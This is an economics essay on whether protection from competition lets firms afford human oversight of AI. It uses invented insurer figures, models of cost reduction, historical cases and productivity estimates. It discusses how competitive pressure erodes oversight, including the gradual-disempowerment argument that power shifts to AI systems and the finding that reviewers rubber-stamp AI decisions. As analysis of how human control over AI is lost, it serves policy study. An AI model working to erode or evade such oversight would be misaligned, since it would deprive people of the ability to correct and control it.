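# Does market power protect human oversight of AI, or concentrate control?

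## Why might protection from competition preserve human oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people have the information, time and authority to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Signing off on an automated decision does not count if the person signing could not have changed it. Such oversight requires paid staff and slows decisions down, so a firm that keeps it usually has higher costs than a firm that does not. Strong competition may then drive the more careful firm out of business. A firm with some protection from competition could afford to keep people in charge even if its rivals do not. The main worry about such protection is concentration risk, the danger that control over AI, and the economic and political power it brings, ends up with very few people.

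In an invented example, two health insurers have a million policyholders each, and both use an AI system to decide claims. Each spends $585 a year per policy on payouts, software, staff and the return investors need to keep their money in the business. One, the reviewing insurer, spends another $15 per policy on people who read a sample of the decisions and all the disputed ones, and who can overturn them. The other, the automated insurer, has no such staff.

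Suppose anyone can open an insurance company and customers choose insurers by price. New firms copy the cheaper method and the price falls to $585. The reviewing insurer now loses $15 million a year. It can raise its price to $600 and lose its customers, or dismiss the reviewers, or pay the losses out of its $60 million in reserves, which would last four years.

Now suppose that no new insurer can enter and that the price stays at $640. The reviewing insurer makes $40 million a year beyond what it needs to stay in business, so it survives even though the automated insurer makes $55 million. Economists call this extra profit a rent. Market power is the ability to hold a price above cost without losing customers to rivals.

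The example leaves out oversight that pays for itself. If the reviewers saved $20 per policy in mistaken payouts and lawsuits, the reviewing insurer would have lower costs than its rival, and competition would spread its practice. The argument for protection therefore applies only to checks that cost a firm more than they bring in. It also depends on the price staying at $640. The automated insurer could charge $599, take every customer and still make money. Its incentive to do this would be much stronger with a drastic cost reduction, which is one so large that a firm can charge its full monopoly price and still undercut rivals using the old method.

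### Market selection

In the competitive version of the example, human oversight can erode even if nobody dislikes it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) described competition as a kind of natural selection, in which profitable firms survive and the rest disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be, even though no driver planned it.

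In another of his illustrations, wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average firm eventually uses less labour. Managers speed up this change by imitating whatever seems to have worked for successful firms. By the same reasoning, a sincere promise from every insurer to keep its reviewers would be weak evidence about how many reviewers the industry will employ in ten years.

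*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of later research, describes two ways that losses remove a firm. A firm that funds itself from past earnings runs out of them, and a firm that needs outside money can't get it from investors. The survey also qualifies Alchian's conclusion. Prices change as money moves between firms, and in some models an inefficient firm can drive out an efficient one, so market selection is better understood as a tendency to favor efficient firms, with exceptions.

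Two features of the theory matter for oversight. The first is that a firm's survival depends on its position relative to its actual competitors, "even if all the competitors loaf", as Alchian put it. If every insurer employs reviewers, none falls behind by doing so. Economists noticed the second, an exception for monopolies, almost at once. Stephen Enke, whom Blume and Easley quote, wrote in 1951 that selection leaves only the most profitable kind of firm where firms actively compete, "rather than constituting a number of isolated monopolies".

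John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He reasoned that close to the most profitable output, profit changes so little that the last improvements may not be worth a manager's trouble (quoted in Alchian and Kessel, 1962, *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*). Weak competition lets a firm carry costs above the minimum, and this slack is also called X-inefficiency, a term that goes back to Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*. He collected results from advisory missions of the International Labour Organization, which rearranged work in factories in India, Burma, Israel and elsewhere. The missions often cut the cost of a unit of output by more than 25%, apparently without new capital, though some Pakistani firms later returned to their old methods. Leibenstein conceded that the factories might not be typical.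 The missions also didn't compare protected firms with exposed ones, so the figures indicate how much slack a firm can carry, but not how much of it weak competition causes. Still, the reviewing insurer's $15 is only 2.5% of its costs, far less than the savings the missions often found.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) did much to apply this reasoning to AI. It starts from the premise that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and so does the influence it gives people even when they don't vote or strike. This can happen because managers, officials and consumers each respond to the incentives they face, without any sudden leap in AI's abilities or plot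 by AI systems.

Competition could push companies to give up human oversight of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then be at a "significant competitive disadvantage" to companies that hand over control, and perhaps unable to compete at all. They write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually give way to those who do not. This is Alchian's mechanism, with selection removing oversight because it is a cost. The argument is a projection from incentives, and we cannot tell from it how large the disadvantage is in any particular industry.

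Market power seems to protect human oversight because higher costs put a firm out of business only when rivals can use them to take its customers. A firm whose customers cannot easily leave can keep paying for slower decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures that would affect even a protected firm. Investors prefer businesses that can grow by copying software instead of training people. Employers pay social contributions and obey minimum-wage laws for human workers, with few equivalents for AI. AI may also come to work at a speed, scale and complexity that people cannot follow, and a firm with enough profit to employ reviewers would still be unable to review decisions that are over before anyone has read them.

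### Three forms of protection

Protection from competition here means anything that lets a higher-cost firm survive. It can come from dominance, a licence that limits entry, or an agreement between rivals.

A dominant firm has an advantage that others cannot quickly copy, such as a patent, many customers who would find it inconvenient to switch, or a scale of production that keeps its costs low. It can therefore charge more than its costs, and the difference is its rent. No authority has to approve this protection. It lasts until an entrant, a new firm trying to take the incumbent's customers, finds a way around the advantage.

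Licences create rents by restricting the number of sellers, so customers compete for a limited supply. Alchian and Kessel counted railroads, buses, airlines, taxis, banks, insurance companies and the medical profession among the American businesses the state sheltered this way. Under an explicit bargain, the government grants a public utility an exclusive market and in return regulates its prices and obliges it to serve. How much of the rent the utility keeps, and whether customers pay for oversight through their bills, depends on the regulator.

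Rivals can also agree with one another where the law allows it or the government approves, which is called permitted coordination. An agreement to keep prices high creates rents directly, much as dominance does, but an agreement about safeguards need not create any. If both insurers agree to employ reviewers, both have costs of $600, and the price can settle at $600 with no extra profit for either. The reviewing insurer survives because its rival no longer has lower costs, not because it has spare money to cover the difference. A third insurer that enters without signing, with costs of $585, would bring back the cost disadvantage unless the law keeps it out or a uniform mandate (a rule requiring oversight of every firm in the market) also binds it.

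### Frontier developers and deploying firms

The insurers in the example, like banks, hospitals and railroads, are deploying firms, meaning they use AI in their own work. Frontier developers, by contrast, build the most capable AI models. They oversee a model largely by testing it before release, monitoring how it behaves in use and being ready to stop or withdraw it. This requires money for staff and computing power, but the time it takes is often the greater burden.

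The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first, and that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that many of AI's harms fall on outsiders, which weakens a company's reason to spend money on preventing them. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not propose that governments shield anyone from competition. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far on how well these work over time.

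Bengio and colleagues describe a related pressure on deploying firms to spend less on safeguards, such as limits on what an AI system may access or do, when these are expensive or slow to develop. But a developer tests a model once before release and can spread the expense over all its users, whereas a deploying firm such as an insurer must spend more on reviewers for every additional claim they read. Barriers to entry also differ. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a sum that had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and this keeps most would-be developers out even without a licence requirement. Deploying firms work in markets that range from crowded ones to legal monopolies.

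Protecting an AI developer from competition does not protect the insurers that use its models, or vice versa. If a single developer dominated the supply of AI models, both insurers would pay its high price, and the reviewing insurer would still be $15 behind. The developer could make human review a condition of sale, which would help the reviewing insurer by binding its rival, but only if the developer wanted to. A developer that dominates its home market may also face rivals abroad. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments, too, may trade off safety measures against progress in AI if they think other countries are not taking similar precautions.

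### What protection leaves open

A firm that can afford oversight may still not choose it. The reviewing insurer makes $40 million a year in the protected market and would make $55 million without its reviewers. This difference matters even without competitors because, as Alchian and Kessel explain, control of a monopoly tends to go to whoever can make the most money from it when investors can freely buy and sell companies. A buyer who planned to dismiss the reviewers could afford to pay more for the insurer than one who planned to keep them. Competition to own the insurer would then select against oversight, even though competition to sell insurance no longer did.

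Alchian and Kessel make an exception for monopolies that the state regulates or watches closely. Such a monopoly may not be able to keep extra profit, so its managers give up little by spending the money inside the firm. Reviewers might be safe in such a company. But Alchian and Kessel's examples of what managers choose are lavish offices, large expense accounts, shorter hours and congenial colleagues. They use the same reasoning to explain data from the economist Gary Becker in which monopolistic firms discriminated against Black workers more than competitive firms did. Protection from competition would therefore preserve human oversight only if managers valued it or someone with authority over them required it.

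Protection from competition may also weaken oversight. Checking a machine's work is tedious, and Leibenstein thought that people make less effort when competitive pressure is light. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI assistance and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A protected insurer could pay reviewers for years while they approved nearly everything, without gaining any real control over the AI's decisions.

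Even diligent reviewers answer to the insurer and apply its rules, and a customer who thinks those rules are unfair has fewer places to go when the market is closed to new firms. Human control by a company is therefore different from control by the public. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the concentration of power in a small group of people from the transfer of power to AI systems. Protection from competition could slow the transfer while making the concentration worse. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that companies use economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign. A protected firm can spend its rents on lobbying to keep its protection as well as on reviewers.

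## When can a rival without human oversight displace a dominant firm?

Whether rivals without human oversight can win a dominant firm's customers depends on how much lower their costs are and how hard it is to enter the market or switch suppliers. Economists have studied this problem mainly for inventions that reduce production costs. Their results also apply to a firm that cuts costs by dropping oversight, provided customers regard what it sells as the same product.

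### Drastic and non-drastic cost reductions

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked how much an inventor could earn from a cheaper way of making an existing product. The inventor would like to charge the monopoly price, which is the most profitable price when there are no competitors. But firms using the old method will sell at any price above their unit cost. If the monopoly price is higher than that cost, the inventor has to charge just under the old cost instead. A cost reduction is called drastic if the entrant's monopoly price is at or below the incumbent's unit cost, and non-drastic if it is above.

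The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Demand is P = 100 − Q, so customers buy 40 units at a price of 60 and 20 at a price of 80. The incumbent's cost is 60 per unit, including its reviewers. An entrant with a unit cost of c makes a profit of (P − c)(100 − P), which is highest at a price of (100 + c)/2, halfway between c and 100. This price is 60 or less only if c is 20 or less, so the entrant's cost must be at least two thirds lower than the incumbent's. An entrant with a cost of 40 would like to charge 70, but the incumbent could undercut that price and still make money.

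The threshold depends on how strongly customers respond to price. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If e is the same at every price and greater than 1, the monopoly price is c/(1 − 1/e), and the test becomes c ≤ 60(1 − 1/e). The entrant's cost must therefore be at least a fraction 1/e below the incumbent's, which means 30 or less if e is 2 and 45 or less if e is 4. A smaller cost cut is enough when e is higher because even a monopolist can add only a small markup if customers readily give up the product. If e is 1 or less, as it may be for necessities, no cost cut is drastic, because the entrant always gains by raising its price towards the incumbent's cost.

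The 2.5% difference in cost between the two invented insurers would be drastic only if e were at least 40, which is implausibly high. Saving the reviewers' wages will therefore rarely be a drastic cost reduction. The difference can be larger if the rival also uses AI for most of its other work while the incumbent still employs people to do it. If the incumbent uses the same AI and adds reviewers, its costs are higher only by the cost of oversight.

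The cost of human oversight depends on how often people check the AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes a software vendor's estimate that an AI agent handles a customer contact for $0.25 to $0.50, compared with $3 to $6 for a person. That is a saving of 83% to 96%, though vendors have a reason to choose flattering figures, and customer contacts are only part of a firm's costs. If a human check costs $6, checking one contact in twenty would add $0.30 per contact and leave most of the saving, while checking every contact would eliminate it.

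### A small cost advantage can be enough

Where products are identical and entry is free, an entrant with even a small cost advantage takes the market. The advantage need not be "drastic", meaning large enough that the incumbent no longer restrains the entrant's price. An entrant with a unit cost of 59 can charge just under 60 and sell all 40 units that customers want at that price. The incumbent loses its customers just as it would to an entrant with a cost of 20, but the entrant's profit is about 40 instead of 1,600.

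An incumbent can hold out for a while if part of its cost is money already spent. If 10 of the 60 pays for buildings and computer systems that it cannot resell, it can keep selling at any price above 50 until those need replacing. But it has to pay reviewers' wages every month, so dismissing the reviewers is one of the quickest ways for it to save cash.

A barrier to entry protects the incumbent for longer. Suppose each customer would pay 15 more per unit to stay with the incumbent than to buy from a newcomer. If the incumbent sells at 60, an entrant must charge less than 45 to win its customers, so the incumbent survives until the entrant's cost falls below 45. A fixed cost of entry can have the same effect. An entrant that must spend 600 a year before serving anyone, and expects to sell 40 units, needs an extra 15 per unit to recover that cost.

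| Entrant's unit cost | Outcome with no barrier | Outcome with a barrier worth 15 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Entrant takes the market at just under 60 | Incumbent survives and can charge up to 74 |
| 50 | Entrant takes the market at just under 60 | Incumbent survives and can charge up to 65 |
| 40 | Entrant takes the market at just under 60 | Entrant takes the market at just under 45 |
| 20 | Entrant takes the market at about 60, its monopoly price | Entrant takes the market at just under 45 |
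| 10 | Entrant takes the market at 55, its monopoly price | Entrant takes the market at just under 45 |

The barrier is worth less to the incumbent as the entrant's cost falls. With no possible entrant, the incumbent would charge 80 and make a profit of 400. If an entrant could produce at 50, the incumbent could charge no more than 65, and its profit would be 175. At an entrant cost of 45, its profit would be zero. So before an entrant displaces the incumbent, the incumbent loses the profit that might have paid for more oversight.

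The barrier also has to cover the whole difference in costs, including any part unrelated to oversight. If the reviewing insurer is as efficient as its rival in everything else, it needs a barrier of only $15 per policy. But if the rival has also saved $40 per policy by automating sales and administration, and the reviewing insurer hasn't, a $15 barrier is too small. An incumbent that wants to keep human oversight may therefore have to automate its other work quickly.

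### Which barriers does AI weaken?

Switching costs are the time, money and risk of changing supplier. Shapiro (2012) points out in *Competition and Innovation* that when these are high, or customers are attached to a brand, a rival can win few sales even if it offers better value. AI can reduce switching costs. The OECD expects AI search tools and assistants to make offers easier for customers to compare and to bring in people who had not been looking. If an assistant could check every insurance renewal and fill in the forms for a new policy, many customers would no longer pay $15 to avoid the trouble of switching. But a system that ranks offers can steer customers towards particular suppliers, and a dominant firm might pay to be favoured.

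The costs of entry are falling for many deploying firms too. According to the OECD, AI lets small teams do customer support, compliance checks and forecasting that used to take large departments. In one experiment it reports, software developers using an AI assistant finished coding tasks up to 55% faster. New firms can also pay to use an existing model instead of training their own. But they still need data systems, security and staff who understand the technology, which are hardest for small firms to afford. Connecting AI to old computer systems is also expensive, but mainly for incumbents, since a new firm has no old systems.

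AI may make data either a weaker or a stronger barrier to entry. An insurer with decades of claims records can judge risks that a newcomer would have to guess. AI sometimes makes other information an adequate substitute. The OECD describes lenders in Africa that assess people without a credit history from their phone use and past transactions. But firms can use their private records to adapt a general AI model to their own work, which makes those records more valuable. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that incumbents in the markets that supply AI may become entrenched in the long run, especially in hardware and data.

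A licence that limits entry is a legal barrier, and a fall in the entrant's costs does not remove it.

Some customers may value human review. If they would pay $15 a year to have a person reconsider a rejected claim, the insurer that offers review can charge for its reviewers and needs no other protection from rivals. It would still lose the customers who care only about price. It would also have to convince the others that its review is real, which is hard when few of them ever see it. A rival could advertise human review and provide only a nominal sign-off. Customers would also have less reason to pay for review if AI made fewer mistakes.

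Among firms that deploy AI, the technology seems likely to lower several barriers and increase the cost advantage of rivals that rely on it fully. Both effects could weaken an incumbent's protection. There is still little evidence of how large these effects are, and the OECD describes its own examples as illustrative rather than authoritative.

### Who adopts the cheaper method first?

A dominant firm can also adopt the cheaper method before any entrant arrives. Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from such a method than an inventor who serves a competitive industry. In the illustration, a monopolist with a unit cost of 60 sells 20 units at 80 and earns 400. If it cuts its unit cost to 40, it sells 30 units at 70 and earns 900, a gain of 500.

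Now suppose many competing firms have a cost of 60 per unit and sell 40 units between them at that price. An inventor licenses the new method to them for a royalty of 20 per unit. Their cost per unit, including the royalty, is still 60, so price and quantity stay the same, and the inventor collects 800.

The monopolist gains less partly because its new profit replaces a profit it was already making, which economists call the replacement effect. With a drastic cost reduction, such as a cut from 60 to 20, the monopolist's profit would rise from 400 to 1,600, a gain of 1,200, while the inventor would earn the full 1,600. The difference of 400 is the old monopoly profit. With a smaller cut, the monopolist also gains less because it sells fewer units on which to save money. Arrow proved that the monopolist gains less than the inventor from a cost reduction of any size.

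Disruption gives a monopolist another reason to delay changing its production method. The change may reduce output for a time, and each lost sale costs the firm more when the profit on it is high. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* bases a theory of slow adoption on this point. In the illustration, losing 10 units during the change would cost the monopolist 200 in profit, while competitive firms that sell at cost would lose none.

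These arguments suggest that a well-protected firm will be slow to replace people with AI, even if its managers don't care about oversight. It may still do so eventually, since the monopolist would still gain 500. Arrow also assumed that no one could challenge the monopolist, even with a better method. He thought a temporary monopoly that new inventions could overturn was closer to competition.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that an incumbent threatened by entry has more to lose. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) compares their model to an auction. An incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent on the new method, and whichever spends more is certain to get it. In the illustration, an entrant with a cost of 40 would charge just under 60 and earn 800, so it would bid up to 800. The incumbent would earn 900 if it won and nothing if it lost, because the entrant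 would undercut it, so it would bid up to 900 and win. The incumbent can bid more because its win would keep the market a monopoly, while competition would reduce the two firms' combined profit. With a drastic cost reduction, this advantage disappears because either firm would earn the full monopoly profit, so both would bid the same.

The cheaper method is worth 500 to the incumbent if no one else can use it, but 900 if a rival would otherwise get it. A firm with partial protection from competition may therefore give up human oversight sooner than one with complete protection. The prospect of a rival entering can be enough to cause this, even if no customers leave.

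Other economists soon questioned the strong assumptions behind Gilbert and Newbery's result. Salant (1982) argued in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the result fails if the winner can sell the patent, because an entrant that is better at research would then always win the race. Jennifer Reinganum showed in a 1983 model that uncertainty about who will succeed can lead the incumbent to spend less than its challenger on a drastic invention, because the incumbent still earns its old profit while the research goes on. Gilbert accepts this but says that for some non-drastic inventions the incumbent can still spend more than twice as much as the entrant. He also cites John Vickers's work on markets with several similar incumbents, where a newcomer can gain more from a small cost reduction than any of the incumbents can.

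The patent race is an imperfect model of AI adoption. An insurer usually can't buy the exclusive right to automate its claims, because developers sell similar models to its rivals. An insurer threatened by a new entrant still has a reason to automate first, because doing so can discourage entry. Once its cost is 40, an entrant with the same cost would have no advantage and could not recover the expense of setting up. Automating first cannot stop an entrant with even lower costs.

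### Encyclopedias and steel

*Encyclopaedia Britannica* lost its position to a much cheaper product within a few years. In the early 1990s, its 32 printed volumes sold for $1,600, and people regarded it as the standard encyclopedia. Microsoft then released *Encarta*, an encyclopedia on CD, at a list price of $49.95, about 97% less, and sold it to computer makers for even less. By 1996, Britannica's sales had fallen to about $325 million, half their 1990 level, according to *Britannica and Encarta* (Backus and Cabral, 2001).

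Microsoft did this with content from Funk & Wagnalls, which the chapter *Pricing Information* in *Information Rules* describes as a second-tier encyclopedia reduced to supermarket sales. Britannica's reputation was a barrier, but too few customers valued it enough to pay the difference in price. The evidence here is about prices rather than costs, so it does not establish that the cost reduction was drastic in Arrow's sense. CDs also had features that books lacked, so price may not fully explain why customers switched. Still, the case is a reason not to rely on customers paying much more for careful work.

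If Gilbert and Newbery were right about threatened incumbents, Britannica had a strong reason to act early. It offered digital versions, at first online for $2,000 a year, then to households for $120 a year, and in 1996 on CD for $200. By 2001 the CD cost $59.95. *The Reference Wars* (Greenstein, 2017) uses new source material to show that Britannica's managers understood the threat and had the technology to respond. They struggled because conflict between the company's print and digital businesses delayed the new products. The owners sold the firm in distress in 1996. An incumbent with the most to lose can therefore still adopt a new technology too late.

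Established producers in the American steel industry fared better, though they were a group of companies, not a single dominant firm. Their integrated mills made steel from iron ore, while the newer minimills melted scrap in electric furnaces. In *Reallocation and technology*, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) followed individual plants from 1963 to 2002. The minimills' market share rose sharply, but they did not drive out integrated production entirely. According to *The productivity impact of new technology*, a summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, the plants that closed were the less productive integrated ones.

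Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute a third of the industry's productivity growth to the replacement of integrated mills by minimills. They also find that competition from minimills made the surviving integrated producers more productive. They call the minimill a "drastic new technology", but it did not meet Arrow's test across the whole industry, because some integrated mills could still cover their costs.

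The steel producers that survived pressure from cheaper rivals learned to make more steel from the same resources, rather than relying only on a barrier to protect them. A bank or an insurer could similarly survive by finding savings elsewhere and keeping its reviewers. But it could also survive by dismissing them, so we could not tell from its continued dominance whether people still controlled its AI.

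## How large a cost advantage would make a protected firm drop oversight?

A dominant firm can lose human oversight in two ways. A rival without oversight may gain a cost advantage too large for the firm's protection to offset, leaving the firm unable to afford its reviewers. Or the firm may still be able to afford them, but its owners would rather have the money. Stronger protection increases the cost advantage a rival would need to force the firm to drop oversight, but the owners could choose to drop it even if the firm had no rivals.

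### When the firm can no longer afford it

The numbers in this illustration are hypothetical. Suppose a product used to cost $100 to make, and human oversight accounted for a share h of that. AI then divides all the other costs by k and leaves the cost of oversight as it was. A firm with oversight now has a unit cost of 100h + 100(1 − h)/k, while a firm without it has a unit cost of 100(1 − h)/k. The first divided by the second is

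1 + hk/(1 − h)

If h is 10% and k is 10, the other costs fall from $90 to $9. The firm with oversight then has costs of $19 and its rival has costs of $9, a ratio of 2.1. If k is 100, the firm with oversight cuts its costs by 89%, to $10.90, but its rival's costs fall to $0.90, a ratio of 12.1.

If protection lets the firm survive with costs up to 1.5 times its rival's, that protection fails once k passes 4.5 when h is 10%, or 24.5 when h is 2%. In general, if the firm can survive with costs up to R times its rival's, protection fails at k = (R − 1)(1 − h)/h. The threshold therefore depends heavily on h, the share of its costs the firm spent on oversight before AI arrived.

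The ratio is the right measure only for some barriers. The gap between the two firms stays at $10 per unit however cheap the rest of the work becomes. If customers would pay $10 more per unit to avoid the nuisance of switching, the firm survives at any k. If they stay because they would pay up to 50% more for a familiar brand, that premium is $45 per unit when the rival's cost is $90, but only $4.50 when it is $9, which doesn't cover the gap. The switching barrier can also weaken as prices fall, because customers may buy more. A customer who now buys ten units instead of one would save $100 by switching, and would still face the nuisance only once.

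AI can't cut every cost, which also limits k. If it leaves half of the other costs untouched, k cannot exceed 2. Insurers spend most of their money on payouts. Suppose $100 of the reviewing insurer's $585 in other costs goes to sales and administration, and AI removes 90% of that. The reviewing insurer's costs are then $510 per policy, against $495 for a rival without reviewers, a ratio of only 1.03. To bring k to 4.5, AI would have to eliminate 78% of costs other than oversight. That is most plausible in work where almost all the cost is staff time, such as bookkeeping, software or customer support, and much less plausible for a railroad.

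### What cost gaps do real markets tolerate?

Firms with very different costs often survive in the same industry. Syverson found that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. If the two pay the same prices for those inputs, the weaker plant's unit cost is 1.92 times as high. Syverson adds that nearly every study of the subject finds large and lasting gaps. But some of the measured difference may come from better products or higher local prices, so 1.92 probably overstates the cost disadvantage an ordinary manufacturer can survive.

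Another rough guide is the markup, the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup of American firms rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%. Firms that already had high markups accounted for most of the increase. The median did not change, so a typical firm had no more room to carry extra costs than in 1980.

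Those figures are now in dispute. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment under the same title, found that the original code dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article did not mention. When they restored those observations and left out finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. Markups within existing firms fell on average, while sales moved towards firms with high markups. De Loecker and his co-authors replied that a few outliers in the pharmaceutical industry produced the new result, but Benkard and colleagues got much the same answer after removing that industry completely. Both sides still find that the highest markups have risen, although the increase in the top tenth is about half as large in the full data.

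The table puts these figures into the formula.

| Cost ratio the firm can survive | Basis | k at which protection fails if h is 10% | If h is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | Average markup in 2016 outside finance, Benkard and colleagues | 3.2 | 17 |
| 1.5 | Hypothetical | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| 1.61 | Average markup in 2016, De Loecker and colleagues | 5.5 | 30 |
| 1.92 | Productivity gap between plants, Syverson | 8.3 | 45 |

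The two rows based on markups overstate how much the firm could spend on oversight. A markup also has to cover research, buildings and head office, so only part of it is rent available for reviewers. The rows also assume that the firm could keep its price when a cheaper rival appeared. The data are of little use for banks and insurers. Benkard and colleagues explain that the accounts count interest as income but usually leave interest payments out of costs. As a result, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a measured markup of 2,130% in 2016.

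### How much cheaper is AI than skilled work?

On speed alone, AI already exceeds every limit in the 10% column. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of tests based on auditors' working papers, reports that AI agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes on tasks that auditors estimated at 2 to 12 hours, making the agents roughly 10 to 100 times as fast. But the estimates exclude senior review and the correction of mistakes, which are the costs at issue here.

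The price of AI has also fallen sharply. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports how 24 models did on 690 office tasks. One of them, Qwen3.5, did better than the leading model of 2024 at about a hundredth of the cost, though even the best model failed one task in forty. A hundredfold fall in the price of AI doesn't raise k a hundredfold, because once the software costs cents where a worker cost dollars, further price cuts hardly change the firm's total costs.

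Gains are much smaller where people stay involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave participants the same programming problem and randomly assigned them an older or a newer Anthropic model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). This was a pilot, and it compared two models, not AI with no AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company that didn't limit their use of AI tools (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output of code changes by a factor of about 1.5.

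OpenAI's figures for its own staff fall in the same range. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated that its agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). If a team with 60% of its people and the agents is as good as a full team without them, each person's output has risen by a factor of about 1.7. However, the survey choice was hypothetical, and the respondents like the tools.

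Heavy use of AI is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of it a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes growth that would soon make these figures out of date. The simulations in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) count developers' pay, the agents' fees and the damage from bugs that reach customers. In most of them, the cheapest team still spends more on people than on agents.

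For whole firms, then, k is probably closer to 2 than to 10 today, even in software. If h is 10%, a k of 2 gives a ratio of 1.2, which is within the limit in every row of the table. But k is low partly because people still spend time directing and checking the work, and a rival without oversight would save that time. The rest of the shortfall comes from tasks that agents fail at, and that part is shrinking fast at OpenAI.

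### Delay

Oversight takes time as well as money, and the same formula works for hours. Suppose an auditor needs six hours to prepare a file and a senior colleague needs one hour to review it. Review is then a seventh of the total time. If AI prepares the file in ten minutes, the job takes 70 minutes with review, which is seven times as long as without it. A firm with large rents can hire more reviewers so that no file waits in a queue, but each file still needs an hour of review.

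He and colleagues describe what happened when the review queue grew at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many completed code changes per engineer within a year. The volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did more human reviewing than before, but the volume of changes grew faster.

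Some mistakes also take a long time to show. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define the cost of verifying a task as the expert's wage multiplied by the time the true result takes to appear, divided by the expert's experience. They count the whole wait as a cost, even if the checking takes only an hour, because someone is liable for an undetected error throughout. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often foresee the result. But if experts' pay rises faster than their speed, verification still becomes more expensive.

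Delay is less dangerous for a protected firm, because a firm that waits a month for a review keeps its customers and loses only the extra profit it would have made that month. That loss still grows as AI improves. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. At that pace, a month's delay gives up nearly as much progress as two months' delay used to. The estimate is uncertain because METR had no controlled experiment, and the plausible range is 1.5 to 2.8.

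### When the owners no longer want to pay

With the earlier demand curve, P = 100 − Q, a monopolist gains 500 a year in profit by cutting its unit cost from 60 to 40, and 1,200 by cutting it to 20. If keeping people in control means keeping the whole old process, the owners give up that profit. With no rivals to undercut it, the firm can keep the old process indefinitely, but each improvement in AI increases the profit given up.

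The owners give up less if the firm automates everything except oversight. The next table starts from the same cost of 60, including 6 for oversight, and again there is no rival.

| k | Unit cost with and without oversight | Cost ratio | Profit given up by keeping oversight | As a share of the profit available without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 54 | 1.1 | 129 | 24% |
| 4.5 | 18 and 12 | 1.5 | 255 | 13% |
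| 10 | 11.4 and 5.4 | 2.1 | 275 | 12% |
| 100 | 6.5 and 0.5 | 12.1 | 289 | 12% |

As the cost ratio rises without limit, the profit given up more than doubles at first and then levels off, never exceeding 291. As a share of the available profit, it halves. An advance in AI from k = 10 to k = 100 could therefore ruin a partly protected firm that keeps oversight, but it would hardly change the choice facing the owners of a fully protected one. This helps the case for protection, provided that the protection is nearly complete and the owners already had a reason to pay for oversight.

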